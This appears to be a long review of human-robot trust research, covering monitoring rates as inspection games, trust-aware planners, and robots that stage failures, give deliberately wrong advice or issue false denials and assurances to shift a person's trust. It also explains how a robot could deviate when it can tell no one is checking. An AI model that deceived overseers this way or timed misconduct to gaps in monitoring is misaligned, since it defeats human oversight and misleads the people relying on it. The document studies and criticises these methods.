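As in the model, every plan the robot chose would have reached the goal if nobody had stopped it, and Zahedi and Sreedharan report no failures. Looking away therefore always earned the most points. Someone who labeled images every time could earn 2,000 points, while someone who watched every round and never intervened could earn only 1,000.

The experiment therefore can't distinguish warranted trust from unwarranted trust. Suppose some participants had supervised a robot that chose its plans in the same way but had a faulty map and sometimes got stuck. If people had trusted it less than the reliable robot, their trust would have depended at least partly on reliability. If they had trusted both equally, the robot's early compliance would have won their trust whether or not the robot was reliable. A planner that earns trust by behaving as expected could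 win unwarranted trust, because behaving as expected on an easy errand is little evidence that a later shortcut will work.

Participants who distrusted the robot also had little chance to find out they were wrong. If they stopped it at what looked like a dead end, they never saw it pass through. To learn that the strange plan worked, they had to let the robot continue and risk losing points. This may be one reason trust in the robot that always deviated stayed so low.

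The low scores are harder to interpret because one of the questionnaire's four questions is about how predictable the robot's behavior is from moment to moment. A surprising route therefore lowers the score even if the participant is sure that the coffee will arrive. Someone who rates the robot 8 out of 10 on every question has a trust score of 0.8, and changing only the predictability rating to zero lowers it to 0.6. That drop is about as large as the difference between the trust-aware robot and the random one in the last round.

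### A separate study with videos

A separate experiment in Zahedi's dissertation gives a different picture of how people react to an unexpected plan. The 123 participants, recruited online, learned about a robot arm and its task and had their trust measured before and after they watched one video. They couldn't stop the robot, so those who saw a strange plan also saw how it ended.

In one task, the robot had to put a purple block in a bowl in the easiest way. One purple block was within easy reach, but in one version of the video the robot moved some red blocks to get another purple block underneath them. Trust rose among the 21 people who watched this version, with an effect size of 0.65, although Zahedi had expected the needless work to lower it. These viewers also became much more confident that the robot could do its job, but their ratings of how understandable and predictable it was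 hardly changed. When the robot failed to lift a heavy block in a different task, trust fell sharply.

These results suggest that people may forgive an odd method if they see the robot finish the job. The two experiments differ, though. The robot arm's detour was wasteful but clearly possible, while most of the office robot's shortcuts looked impossible on the participant's map. The video study also measured trust after a single task, so it can't show whether people would keep forgiving a robot that behaved oddly every day.

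Another pair of videos tested whether people trust a robot less when it works against their wishes. Participants wanted the robot to help a friend win a block-stacking contest. When it helped the friend's rival instead, trust fell only slightly among the 18 people who saw this, and the change was not significant. The questionnaire may not have captured the effect of helping the rival. Its five questions meant to measure trust in the robot's purpose were all about whether the robot would complete its task or function properly, not whom it would help, so a robot that stacked blocks efficiently for the rival could still score well.

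Zahedi also points out that compliance doesn't always build trust. Someone who expects a robot to be slow and clumsy will find a slow, clumsy plan explicable, but has no reason to trust the robot more after seeing it. The 2023 experiment didn't test this case, because every compliant plan was the shortest route on the participant's map and so was a good plan by their standards. Explanations may also fail to build trust, because a supervisor who already distrusts a robot may take its explanation for an excuse. None of the four robots explained its plans, so the results don't show whether a short message about the open passage would have earned as much trust as taking the long way round.

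## How often a supervisor must check to keep a robot to the safe plan

In the coffee experiment every plan worked, so supervisors who stopped watching lost nothing. Not watching is riskier when a shortcut can cause damage that the supervisor is responsible for. In *To Monitor Or Not*, Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati (2019) asked how rarely a supervisor who has no reason to trust the robot can check it and still keep it to a safe plan. In their delivery example, inspecting a little under half of the robot's plans is enough, provided the robot can't predict which ones. But the robot then behaves well because of the checks, so its good behavior is not a reason to stop checking.

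### A robot that works for more than one person

A delivery robot has to bring an employee a coffee from the kitchen and a parcel from reception. Under the safe plan, it delivers the coffee, then goes back along a long corridor for the parcel. It could also put both on one tray and make a single trip. Some supervisors would be happy with that, but others would stop the robot because they think the coffee might spill and ruin the parcel. The robot knows that both kinds of supervisor exist, but not which kind it is working for.

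Carrying out the safe plan costs the robot 14 units, and the single trip costs 10. Computing the plan adds 3.8 units for the safe plan and 3.54 for the single trip. The totals are 17.80 and 13.54, so the single trip saves 4.26 units.

The robot can prefer the single trip without having bad intentions, since half of its possible supervisors would accept it and the time it saves can go to someone else's errand. Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati (2021), in *Game-theoretic Model of Trust to Infer Human's Observation Strategy of Robot Behavior*, give the example of a self-driving car in a ride-sharing service, whose supervisor expects the shortest route while the passenger wants to avoid hills. They assume that the robot takes the less demanding plan if it can get away with it, but that it never lies by showing the supervisor one plan and then carrying out another.

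The supervisor could tell the robot to keep coffee away from parcels. Sengupta and colleagues answer that people's requirements may conflict, and that the robot would need a way to report the conflict and argue its case. This is a fair point about the car but a weak one about trays, where a single instruction would be enough. The game is a better model when a supervisor has too many requirements to list in advance.

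In the delivery game, unlike with the trust-aware planner, "unsafe" means unsafe in the supervisor's model.

### Why neither side can settle on a fixed choice

The supervisor can inspect the plan before the robot starts, watch the robot carry it out, or do neither. The table shows the costs when the supervisor objects to the single trip. Each cell lists the robot's cost first, then the supervisor's.

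| Robot's plan | Supervisor inspects the plan | Supervisor watches the execution | Supervisor does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 17.80 / 0.95 | 17.80 / 8.00 | 17.80 / 0 |
| Single trip | 23.54 / 1.835 | 26.54 / 9.50 | 13.54 / 20 |

A robot that fails to deliver incurs a penalty of 20. If the supervisor rejects the single trip at the planning stage, the robot incurs this penalty on top of the 3.54 units it spent on planning. A supervisor who is watching stops the robot when it puts the parcel on the tray, after it has spent another 3 units moving around. The supervisor incurs a separate penalty of 20 for finding out too late that the robot broke a rule and taking the blame.

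If the supervisor never checks, the robot makes the single trip, because 13.54 is less than 17.80. The supervisor would then do better to inspect the plan, losing 1.835 instead of 20. If the supervisor always inspects, the robot switches to the safe plan. But inspecting a robot that always follows the safe plan wastes 0.95 units a task, so the supervisor stops, and the robot goes back to the single trip.

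Game theorists call a pair of choices a Nash equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. No pair in the table qualifies. If the supervisor accepts the single trip, there is one equilibrium, in which the robot makes the trip and the supervisor doesn't check.

The game with the objecting supervisor also has an equilibrium in which the supervisor and the robot both choose at random. With the values in the table, the supervisor would inspect 42.6 percent of plans and the robot would make the single trip in about 5 percent of tasks. Sengupta and colleagues reject this solution because a robot that sometimes takes a risky plan can't guarantee safety. They look instead for checking rates that make the safe plan the robot's better choice every time.

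### The trust boundary

Let q_N be the chance that the supervisor doesn't check a task, and q_E the chance that they watch the execution. The remaining probability, 1 − q_E − q_N, is the chance that they inspect the plan. The robot's average cost for the single trip is then:

23.54 × (1 − q_E − q_N) + 26.54 × q_E + 13.54 × q_N = 23.54 + 3q_E − 10q_N

The safe plan is cheaper for the robot if this average is more than 17.80, which rearranges to:

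10q_N − 3q_E − 5.74 < 0

The trust boundary is the line where the left side equals zero. If a supervisor only inspects plans, q_E = 0 and q_N must be below 0.574, so the supervisor must inspect at least 42.6 percent of plans. If a supervisor only watches executions, q_E = 1 − q_N and the condition becomes 13q_N < 8.74, so the supervisor must watch at least 32.8 percent of tasks. Exactly on the boundary, the robot does equally well with either plan, so the supervisor should check slightly more often than these minimums.

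A simpler rule gives the same result. Random checks are enough if the chance of a check, times what the robot loses by being caught, is more than what it saves by deviating. The loss is how much worse the robot does when its deviation is caught than when it goes undetected. This is 23.54 − 13.54 = 10 units with plan inspection and 26.54 − 13.54 = 13 with execution watching. The saving is 4.26, and dividing it by 10 and by 13 gives the two rates.

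If the coffee robot saves 6 units on a single errand by taking the short route and loses 10 by getting caught, the supervisor has to watch more than 60 percent of the time to keep it to the safe plan. On average, participants in the 2023 experiment watched that often only at the two lower trust levels.

The checks also have to be unpredictable. A robot that knew the supervisor inspected every other plan would follow the safe plan when it expected an inspection and make the single trip otherwise. If the robot saves more by deviating than it loses by getting caught, no amount of checking makes the safe plan the better option for it, although a supervisor who checks every time can still stop it every time.

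Sengupta and colleagues calculated this boundary for a supervisor who objects to the single trip, but the robot in their game doesn't know which supervisor it has. If it considers both equally likely, it expects to lose only half as much from a check, because the other supervisor would let the single trip go ahead. By the same calculation, the objecting supervisor would have to inspect about 85 percent of plans or watch about 66 percent of executions. If more than about 57 percent of possible supervisors accept the single trip, plan inspection can't deter the robot from proposing it, and the robot does best to propose it every time and let the supervisors who object turn it down.

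### Why the more frequent check is the cheaper one

A supervisor who watches executions can check less often, because getting caught at that stage costs the robot more. But watching takes far more of the supervisor's time. When the robot follows the safe plan, inspecting it costs the supervisor 0.95 units and watching it costs 8. The average costs per task at the boundary are:

- Plan inspection: 0.426 × 0.95 = 0.40
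- Execution watching: 0.328 × 8 = 2.62

Watching places more than eight times as much burden on the supervisor per check, but it raises the robot's loss by only 30 percent. Combining the two kinds of check doesn't help, since every mixture on the boundary carries a burden between 0.40 and 2.62.

The 0.95 figure is doubtful. Sengupta and colleagues assumed that a plan takes longer to review if the computer took longer to produce it, and 0.95 is five times the 0.19 seconds that their planning program needed. A person's reading time may have little to do with the program's running time. Still, the figure could rise to about 6.2 units before watching became less burdensome than inspecting a plan, so the comparison doesn't depend much on the exact value.

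Inspection can still deter the robot if the supervisor sometimes misses a problem. A supervisor who overlooks half of the risky plans they inspect has to inspect 85 percent of all plans, at a cost of 0.81 units per task, which is still well below 2.62. If they overlook more than about 57 percent, even inspecting every plan doesn't deter the robot.

The assumption that the robot follows its submitted plan matters much more. If it could submit the safe plan and then make the single trip, inspecting the plan would have no effect, and the supervisor would have to watch the robot carry out the task instead. Checking a plan is therefore worthwhile only if something makes the robot follow it, such as a controller that carries out only approved steps.

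### Keeping to an announced rate

When a supervisor checks just above the boundary rate, the robot follows the safe plan every time, so the supervisor could skip the inspection on any particular day and lose nothing. But if the robot expects the supervisor to skip inspections, the safe plan is no longer its best plan. Checking at this rate therefore works only if the supervisor sticks to it and the robot believes the supervisor will.

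Game theorists have studied the same problem in arms control and other kinds of inspection. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys models in which an inspector with limited resources tries to detect or prevent violations. It describes the inspector as a leader, who announces a strategy and commits to it before the other side chooses. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) applies this idea to inspections that can raise false alarms. The inspected party complies under assumptions the paper describes as reasonable.

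In the delivery example, commitment cuts the supervisor's loss by more than half. In the equilibrium where both sides choose at random, the supervisor inspects 42.6 percent of plans but still loses about 0.99 units per task, partly because some single trips go unchecked. A supervisor who commits to inspecting at almost the same rate loses 0.40, because the robot no longer deviates.

Since nobody knows these costs exactly, it is safer to check too often than too rarely. Inspecting 50 percent of plans instead of 42.6 percent adds 0.07 units to the average cost per task. If the supervisor inspects only 40 percent, which is below the boundary, the robot makes the single trip every time and the average cost jumps to about 12.7 units.

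### Thirty-two students with an hour to divide

Sengupta and colleagues tested whether people find a good checking rate on their own. They asked 32 engineering graduate students to imagine that they had an hour to divide between monitoring the robot and grading exam papers for pay. The students saw the payoffs and knew that the robot might choose an easier but riskier plan depending on how much of the hour they monitored it. They divided the hour five times and saw the result each time. The robot did not take their earlier choices into account.

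To keep the task simple, the study combined inspecting plans and watching executions into one option called monitoring. The students' best choice was to monitor for 0.327 of the hour, or just under 20 minutes. This is the rate for watching executions alone, and the full game has a better strategy.

In the first trial, 18 students were cautious and monitored for much longer than they needed to, which cost them grading pay. Another 9 monitored too little, hoping to earn more from grading, but ended up with less because the robot took the risky plan and failed. The other 5 used the payoffs to work out how long to monitor and came close to the optimum. The extreme choices mostly disappeared over the five trials. In the last two, few students monitored for less than a quarter of the hour or more than about 70 percent of it.

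The students still had not found the optimum. A revised version of the paper, *Inference of Human's Observation Strategy for Monitoring Robot's Behavior*, reports that choices in the final trial differed significantly from 0.327 (p = 0.0052). Some of this difference may reflect sensible caution, since a student gives up a little pay by monitoring slightly too long but loses the delivery by monitoring slightly too briefly. But caution doesn't explain all of it, because a group of 15 students did well on average but kept changing their choices, sometimes monitored too little and took large losses. Only 5 students settled safely above the boundary and changed little afterward.

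Real supervisors probably find this harder, because nobody shows them a table of payoffs. They may also be more careful than the students, most of whom finished within five minutes and risked neither their own money nor their reputation. Sengupta and colleagues suspect that people take more chances in such a game than they would at work.

The study also replaced the probability of a check with the share of the hour the supervisor spends watching. These are equivalent only if the robot can't tell when the supervisor is looking. A robot that could see the supervisor pick up the exam papers would follow the safe plan for the 20 minutes it was watched, then switch to the easier one.

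Of the 31 students who answered, 24 said they would follow software that recommended a checking rate. The revised paper reports a test of such advice with 26 other students, who supervised a simulated delivery for seven rounds and could label images once they stopped watching. The researchers advised half of them to watch at least 10 of the safe plan's 29 steps. The two groups differed significantly (p = 0.0145), with the advised students staying closer to the optimum. In the last round, the unadvised group was still significantly off the optimum and the advised group was not, but with only 13 people in the advised group, the test could easily have missed a modest difference. Sengupta and colleagues think such advice is needed because learning by trial and error can be expensive for the supervisor.

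### A good record earned under checks

Suppose the supervisor inspects half of the plans at random and the robot follows the safe plan 100 times in a row. In the delivery game, this record doesn't show that the robot is reliable, because checking at this rate makes the safe plan the better choice even for a robot that would abandon it if nobody looked. It would still be natural for the supervisor to trust the robot and inspect less. *Modeling the Interplay between Human Trust and Monitoring* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2022) estimates how likely people are to monitor at a given level of trust, and the trust-aware planner relies on people's tendency to monitor less as they trust more.

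A robot's record is evidence of reliability only if an unreliable robot would probably have produced a different one. Suppose a supervisor thinks it equally likely that the robot cares about the parcel and that it only minimizes its costs. Either kind of robot would follow the safe plan in all 100 tasks, so the supervisor should still think the two equally likely afterward. The same is true after 1,000 tasks. The record does show that the robot can carry out the safe plan and that the checking rate is high enough.

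In the coffee experiment, people at the highest trust level monitored 23.3 percent of errands on average, which is below both rates calculated for the delivery robot. If the supervisor acted on the record by reducing plan inspections to that level, a robot that only minimizes its costs would switch to the single trip, and the supervisor's average cost would rise from about 0.48 units per task to 15.8.

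To learn more about the robot, the supervisor could announce that nobody will check certain errands on which a spill would do little harm, and examine the parcels afterward. A robot that makes the single trip on these errands has shown that it will sometimes depart from the safe plan when it expects no check. Keeping to the safe plan is weaker evidence about the robot, because it may be behaving well to get less checking on errands where it can save more.

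### What it costs to keep checking

A supervisor who never stops checking wastes effort if the robot would have followed the safe plan anyway. At the boundary, the waste is 0.40 units per task for as long as the robot works. But the supervisor loses 20 units if the robot deviates unchecked, so dropping all checks is worthwhile only if the chance of deviation is below about 2 percent. The supervisor could become confident that the chance is this low by learning how the robot makes trade-offs, or by having an engineer rule out the single trip in its software, but not from a clean record under checks.

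Raising the robot's penalty for a failed delivery would also reduce how much permanent checking the supervisor must do. If the penalty rose from 20 to 50 units, inspecting about 11 percent of plans would be enough, and would lower the supervisor's payoff by 0.10 units per task. The robot's designer sets this penalty, but a very high one could have side effects, such as a robot that refuses any errand a supervisor might interrupt.

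These rates all depend on how much the robot saves by deviating, which can change from one errand to the next. If a longer corridor raised the saving from 4.26 to 8 units and all else stayed the same, the supervisor would have to inspect 80 percent of plans. A supervisor who had learned from experience that 50 percent was enough would not find out about the change until coffee spilled on a parcel.

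The game also covers only one task at a time. *Inference of Human's Observation Strategy for Monitoring Robot's Behavior* claims that the boundary still works in repeated interactions when the stakes are high or the supervisor's trust is hard to observe. That seems right if the checking rate stays fixed, since the robot's choice in one task then has no effect on later checks. If the supervisor responds to what the robot does, a robot that plans ahead may comply under lighter checking because getting caught would bring heavier checks later, or it may comply for a while because it expects the supervisor to start checking less.

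## Robots that raise or lower trust to improve the team's result

The trust-aware coffee robot raised its supervisor's trust by taking a longer route, and it measured that trust from the supervisor's answers to a questionnaire. Other robots estimate trust from people's behavior, and some lower it as well as raise it. In simulations, robots with the same goal as their human partner have failed at easy jobs on purpose and given advice they expected to be wrong, because doing so raised the team's score.

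### Bottles before the wine glass

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2020), a robot arm and a person worked together to clear three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The robot reached for one object at a time, and the person either let it continue or stepped in and moved the object. If the robot succeeded, the team earned 1 point for a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. If it failed, the team lost nothing for a bottle, 4 points for the can and 9 for the glass. The team earned nothing for an object if the person stepped in.

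Let b be the person's estimate of the chance that the robot will succeed. Letting it take the glass is worth 3b − 9(1 − b) points on average, which is positive only if b is above 0.75. Letting it take a bottle is worth b points on average, which is never negative. Someone with doubts about the robot therefore has good reason to stop it from taking the glass, but not from taking a bottle.

In the model, b rises with trust, which runs from 1 to 7. People don't always pick the better option, but they pick it more often when its advantage is larger:

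P(let the robot continue) = 1 / (1 + e^−v)

Here v is the average value of letting the robot continue. Suppose a wary person puts b at 0.6 for every object and a confident person puts it at 0.9. By this formula, the wary person lets the robot take the glass 14 percent of the time and the confident person 86 percent. For a bottle, the figures are 65 and 71 percent.

The robot can't observe trust directly, so it treats the task as a POMDP and updates its estimate of trust after each choice the person makes. If it starts out considering the person equally likely to be wary or confident, its estimated probability that they are wary rises to 86 percent when they stop it at the glass, but only to 55 percent when they stop it at a bottle.

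The robot therefore learns little about a person's trust by moving a bottle, but doing so is a good way to build trust, because the person will probably let the robot continue and then see it succeed. Waiting for trust to grow helps most with the glass, since a robot that never drops it can expect 0.43 points with the wary person and 2.57 with the confident one. The robot has to move every object anyway, so it loses almost nothing by starting with the bottles, unlike the coffee robot, which had to make a detour.

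Chen and colleagues fitted the model to data from 222 online participants, who watched videos of the arm and rated their trust after each object. Including trust improved the predictions of people's choices only slightly, raising the log-likelihood (higher means a better fit) from −156.40 to −153.37. The version with trust has at least three more adjustable parameters, and correcting for them with Akaike's criterion would cancel nearly all of the gain.

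### Fewer interventions with a robot that never failed

The researchers tested the planner against a robot that ignored trust and pursued the highest reward first, taking the glass, then the can, then the bottles. They ran the comparison online with 201 people and in the laboratory with 20 people and a real robot arm. In each group, half the people worked with the planner and half with the other robot.

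Teams with the trust-aware robot scored higher in both settings. The difference was moderate online (d = 0.4, p = 0.006) and very large with the real arm (d = 1.5, p = 0.004). However, only ten people worked with each robot in the real-arm study. Online, participants stepped in 31 percent less often at the glass and 54 percent less often at the can. With the real arm, they stepped in 71 percent less often at the glass and never at the can.

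Trust grew similarly with both robots, so the advantage came mainly from timing. The trust-aware robot reached for the glass after trust had grown, while the other did so when trust was lowest. Early successes also raised trust more than later ones. When Chen and colleagues added this effect to the model, the robot moved the can second instead of fourth.

In these experiments, as in the coffee experiment, the robot always succeeded, so every intervention lost the team points. The results show that handling objects in a good order can prevent needless interventions, but not that people learned how well the robot handles glass. A robot that was good with bottles but dropped glasses would have earned the same trust before it reached for the glass.

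### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that drops the glass nine times in ten. Letting it try yields an average of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points, so the team does best if the person steps in. The planner now has the robot reach for the glass first, while trust is still low.

Next, they cut the reward for a bottle to 0.3 points and allowed the robot to fail deliberately. The robot now starts with the can to find out how much the person trusts it. If the person lets it continue, the robot infers that trust is high and deliberately fails on the bottles, so that the person is more likely to step in at the glass. If the person stops it at the can, trust is already low and the robot does not need to fail deliberately.

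With the smaller reward, three deliberate failures lose the team at most 0.9 points, which is worthwhile if they make the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to take over the glass. With the original reward of one point per bottle, they could lose the team 3 points, and the increase would have to be at least 38 percentage points.

A robot designed to maximize trust, unlike one designed to maximize points, reaches for the glass first because the person will probably stop it and so never see it drop one. Over 10,000 simulated runs each, the trust-maximizing robot averaged −1.67 points and the points-maximizing robot averaged −1.33. The gap is small (d = 0.1), but the reason for it is sound, because once the robot fails with the glass more than a quarter of the time, any trust that keeps the person from stepping in lowers the team's score.

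Chen and colleagues did not test deliberate failure on people. They defend it on the grounds that their arm can't speak and that people may ignore a warning after a long run of good performance, as Tesla drivers may do with their cars' automated driving. But deliberately failing on a bottle misleads the person about how well the robot handles bottles. The failure warns the person about the glass only because the model uses a single trust level for everything the robot does. Someone who judges each object separately might decide that the robot is bad with plastic and good with glass.

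### Asking for help

The table-clearing robot cannot ask the person to take the glass. Asking would earn the same zero points as an intervention, and the robot would not need to fail on purpose first. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) gave a robot the option to ask. In their simulation, the robot collects objects from grocery shelves and succeeds with 75 percent of the hard ones. A success earns 3 points and a failure loses 4. The team gets 1 point if the robot asks the person to collect the object, but none if the person interrupts to collect it.

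An uninterrupted attempt at a hard object is worth an average of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points. The researchers estimated from 33 participants that people with high trust allow 94 percent of these attempts and people with low trust allow 43 percent. Trying is therefore worth about 1.18 points when trust is high and 0.54 when it is low, while asking is worth 1 point.

The best policy over the whole task is to ask for help with hard objects unless the probability of high trust is above about 0.73. Mangalindan and colleagues describe this as building trust when trust is low. But the robot gives up nothing on the current object to build that trust. A robot that considered only the current object would use the same threshold, because 1.25 × (0.43 + 0.51 × 0.73) is almost exactly 1.

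In a test with 18 other people, this robot's teams had a median score of 84, compared with 69 for a robot that never asked. Trust was also higher afterward, at 50.7 against 44.9 on the researchers' questionnaire. Some of the score gain comes from the scoring rule, because the person does the same work after a request as after an interruption but earns a point only for the request. In the group's second experiment, *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024), the median score was again higher with asking (65.75 against 57), and there were fewer interruptions in total (16 against 23).

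### Wrong advice for a contrary person

The robots described so far act while a person decides whether to intervene. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that only gives advice. The robot and a human partner search 15 sites in a town. At each site, the robot goes in first to scan for threats, then recommends that the person enter with or without heavy protective gear.

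The person's trust depends on how often the advice turns out to be right. The simulation uses the model from *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020), which adds a fixed amount to one running total, α, after each success and a fixed amount to another, β, after each failure. Trust follows a Beta distribution, a probability curve over the values from 0 to 1, with an average of α / (α + β). Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had supervised simulated drones, and its predictions typically differed from the participants' reported trust by about 0.07.

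In the reconnaissance simulation, a success adds 10 to α and a failure adds 20 to β, because failures usually affect trust more. If α is 100 and β is 50, trust is 0.67. Correct advice raises it to 0.69 and wrong advice lowers it to 0.59. As α and β grow, each new experience changes trust less.

The person follows the advice with a probability equal to their trust. Guo and colleagues compared two assumptions about what the person does the rest of the time. In the disuse model, the person ignores the robot and relies on their own information. In the reverse-psychology model, the person does the opposite of what the robot recommends.

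The simulation gives each outcome at a site a penalty that combines injury and lost time. Entering without gear carries a penalty of 6 units if the site is safe and 110 if there is a threat. With gear, the penalties are 50 and 61. If the chance of a threat is 10 percent, the average penalty is 16.4 units without gear and 51.1 with it, so the robot should advise against wearing gear at that site.

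Now suppose trust is only 0.3. The table gives the expected cost of each recommendation. In the disuse column, the person also estimates a 10 percent chance of danger from their own information, and wears the gear with that probability.

| Robot's advice | Distrustful person ignores it | Distrustful person does the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Go without gear | 18.8 | 40.7 |
| Wear gear | 29.2 | 26.8 |

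If the person ignores unwelcome advice, honesty is better at any level of trust above zero. If the person does the opposite of unwelcome advice, misleading advice is better whenever trust is below 0.5, and in this example it saves 13.9 units.

The misleading advice then looks wrong nine times in ten, which lowers trust further and makes the person more likely to do the opposite of what the robot advises. If trust falls from 0.3 to 0.265, misleading advice at a similar site saves 16.3 units. A person with no trust would be as easy to steer as one with complete trust. The robot therefore has a reason to keep trust low, even though it has the same objective as the person.

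The result depends on people actually behaving this way. The evidence that Guo and colleagues cite for reverse psychology comes from people dealing with other people, not with robots. A robot that wrongly expects a person to be contrary can harm the team's result. In simulations with an accurate robot, a starting trust of 0.33 and a person who used their own judgment, the mission's total loss was 809 units if the robot expected a contrary person and 711 if it had the right model.

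### A reward for gaining trust

To discourage misleading advice, Guo and colleagues gave the robot a bonus whenever its action raised trust. The bonus shrinks over the mission, from about 30 units at the first site to 6 at the fifth and almost nothing at the last. This rewards honesty early on, but at the last site the robot still misleads a contrary person with low trust.

With an accurate robot and a starting trust of 0.67, the bonus raised final trust from 0.60 to 0.63 and the mission's cost only slightly, from 798 to 801 units. With a contrary person and a starting trust of 0.33, where the problem was worst, the bonus raised final trust only from 0.22 to 0.35 and increased the cost from 768 to 833 units. A robot that expected people to use their own judgment, and so had no reason to mislead them, reached a trust of 0.48 with the same contrary person, at a cost of 877 units.

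*Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) replaces this bonus with one that limits how much performance the robot will give up. The designer assigns a value Φ to each state of trust. After each site, the robot receives γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state), where γ is the discount factor. Over N sites, the discounted bonuses add up to γ^N × Φ(final state) − Φ(starting state), because the values in between cancel. By limiting how much Φ can vary at the end of the mission, the designer limits what the robot can gain by pursuing trust, and therefore how much task reward it will give up.

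In their simulation, the robot still gave misleading advice with a limit of zero, and did so less with a limit of 30 units. With a limit of 300, it gave honest advice in most states of trust, but that limit is large given that the loss at a single site is between 6 and 110 units. The method also works only if the mission ends. In an endless mission, the discounted final term would shrink to zero, and the bonus would not change the robot's best policy, which would still include misleading advice.

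Both bonuses encourage honesty because in this model only correct advice raises trust. If a robot could also raise trust through what it says after a mistake, it could earn the bonus without being more reliable.

### Explaining, apologizing and denying

In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) studied what a robot can say after a failure. Participants in an online experiment sorted medicines in a simulated hospital. For each of 60 deliveries, they either let a robot drive itself or steered it. The robots completed 75 percent of the deliveries they attempted on their own, and after each failure the robot gave one of four kinds of message.

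From the choices of 16 people, the researchers estimated how often trust moved between a high and a low state after each message.

| Message | Example | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short explanation | It mixed up the room numbers | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation | A smudge on the camera confused it, and staff have cleaned the lens | 74% | 10% |
| Apology and promise | It is sorry and won't let it happen again | 67% | 4% |
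| Denial | Someone gave it the wrong room information | 88% | 0% |

Denial was best at preventing a loss of trust, and a long explanation was best at restoring it. But a successful delivery restored low trust 21 percent of the time, about twice as often as the best message. The differences between messages are uncertain because even if participants had sent the robot in all 960 of their choices, it would have failed only about 240 times, or 60 times per message. Every failure came with a message, so the study can't show whether denial works better than saying nothing.

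Other research has found mixed results on repairing trust. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which blaming outside factors repaired trust best, which fits the result for denial. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites experiments in which an apology that accepted blame worked better than denial, and denial was sometimes worse than no response. It also reports that trust falls more sharply when a robot breaks a promise.

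Restoring trust in the delivery robots did not help participants score more points. A successful robot delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering the robot by hand earned 30. At a 75 percent success rate, sending a robot earned 12.5 points on average, so participants would have scored more by steering every time. The robots would have needed to succeed about 87 percent of the time for sending them to earn as much as steering. The points don't count the effort saved by sending a robot, but by the experiment's scoring, participants with low trust judged the robots more accurately.

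The long explanations also claimed that someone had fixed the problem or was fixing it. This was false, since the success rate stayed at 75 percent. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when the robot is at fault, but the same warning should apply to explanations that give false assurances.

### Correcting trust or manipulating it

A robot that shares a person's goal won't exploit them for its own ends, but it can still manipulate their trust by misleading them for the team's benefit. The reconnaissance robot had the same goal as its partner, a quick mission without injuries, and still gave advice it expected to be wrong.

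Later experiments by the same group tested whether people trust a robot more when it adopts their priorities. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) reports two studies with 54 people in total on a similar search mission. Participants decided for themselves how to weigh their health against lost time. One robot learned their priorities but used them only to predict how they would respond to its advice, and another adopted those priorities as its own. Adopting them increased trust without changing objective performance when the robots started without a good estimate of people's priorities, but had no clear benefit when they started with one. These robots assumed that a distrustful person would use their own judgment, so the experiments did not test the reverse-psychology result.

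Another possible test is whether trust moves toward the robot's real reliability. The bottles-first robot passes this test because it never failed and people began with too little trust in it. The delivery robots' assurances don't pass, because they raised trust in robots that were no more reliable than before.

A robot can get around this test by changing its own record. In the reconnaissance simulation, even an honest robot that knew the exact danger would be right about whether there was a threat only about 75 percent of the time. A robot that always recommended the opposite would be right about 25 percent of the time. Over 15 sites, its advice would lower a person's trust from 0.33 to about 0.21, close to the 0.22 in the simulation. The person would then judge the advice accurately but underestimate what the robot knows. Similarly, someone who has seen the table-clearing arm fail on three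 bottles is right to expect it to fail on the next one. It is better to compare the person's trust with how well the robot would do if it tried.

Trust can be inaccurate even when a robot's record is honest. In Guo and Yang's model, if a failure counts twice as much as a success, trust in a robot that is right 75 percent of the time settles at 0.75 / (0.75 + 2 × 0.25) = 0.6. A designer might want to close that gap, but would have to know the right level of trust. The 2023 reward paper by Guo and colleagues describes a bonus for moving trust toward a chosen level instead of always upward, although they simulated only the version that raises it.

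We can also ask whether the person would accept the method if they knew about it. The three main studies don't report asking participants this, and people's answers might depend on how things turned out. But we can at least ask whether the method would still work. A robot could announce that it will start with the bottles so that the person can see how it handles them, and the person would learn just as much from watching. A robot that asks for help already does so openly. Misleading advice stops working as intended once the person knows that the robot recommends the opposite of what it believes, and a false denial fails once the person learns it is false.

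Deliberate failure is harder to judge, because it leads the person to make the right decision about the glass. If the robot admitted that it had failed on the bottles deliberately, those failures would no longer be a reason to doubt its grip. To explain why, it would have to say that it drops nine glasses in ten, which is what the person needed to know. There is little justification for staging failures when the robot can say this and the person will listen.

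Being open about a method doesn't guarantee accurate trust. A robot that overestimates how well it can grip could announce that it will start with the bottles, do so, and still leave the person too confident when it reaches for the glass.

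## Robots that mislead a trusting partner

The reconnaissance robot gave advice it expected to be wrong, but it was working toward the same outcome as its partner. A robot whose goals differ from its partner's can mislead for its own benefit. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) treats this case as a two-player game. The robot has information about both players' goals, while the person knows only their own and has to infer the robot's from its actions. If the person takes those actions at face value, the robot can gain by acting as if work is harder for it than it is.

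Here, the person trusts the robot by assuming that it isn't acting to influence them, rather than by leaving it unwatched. The robot can mislead them this way only if they are paying attention, unlike the coffee robot, whose shortcuts worked best when nobody was looking.

### Four models of the person

The robot's best behavior depends on what it expects the person to believe. Losey and Sadigh compared four possibilities:

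- Fully informed: the person already knows the robot's objective, so the robot has nothing to gain by pretending.
- Teachable: the robot assumes it can make the person believe that it has any objective it chooses.
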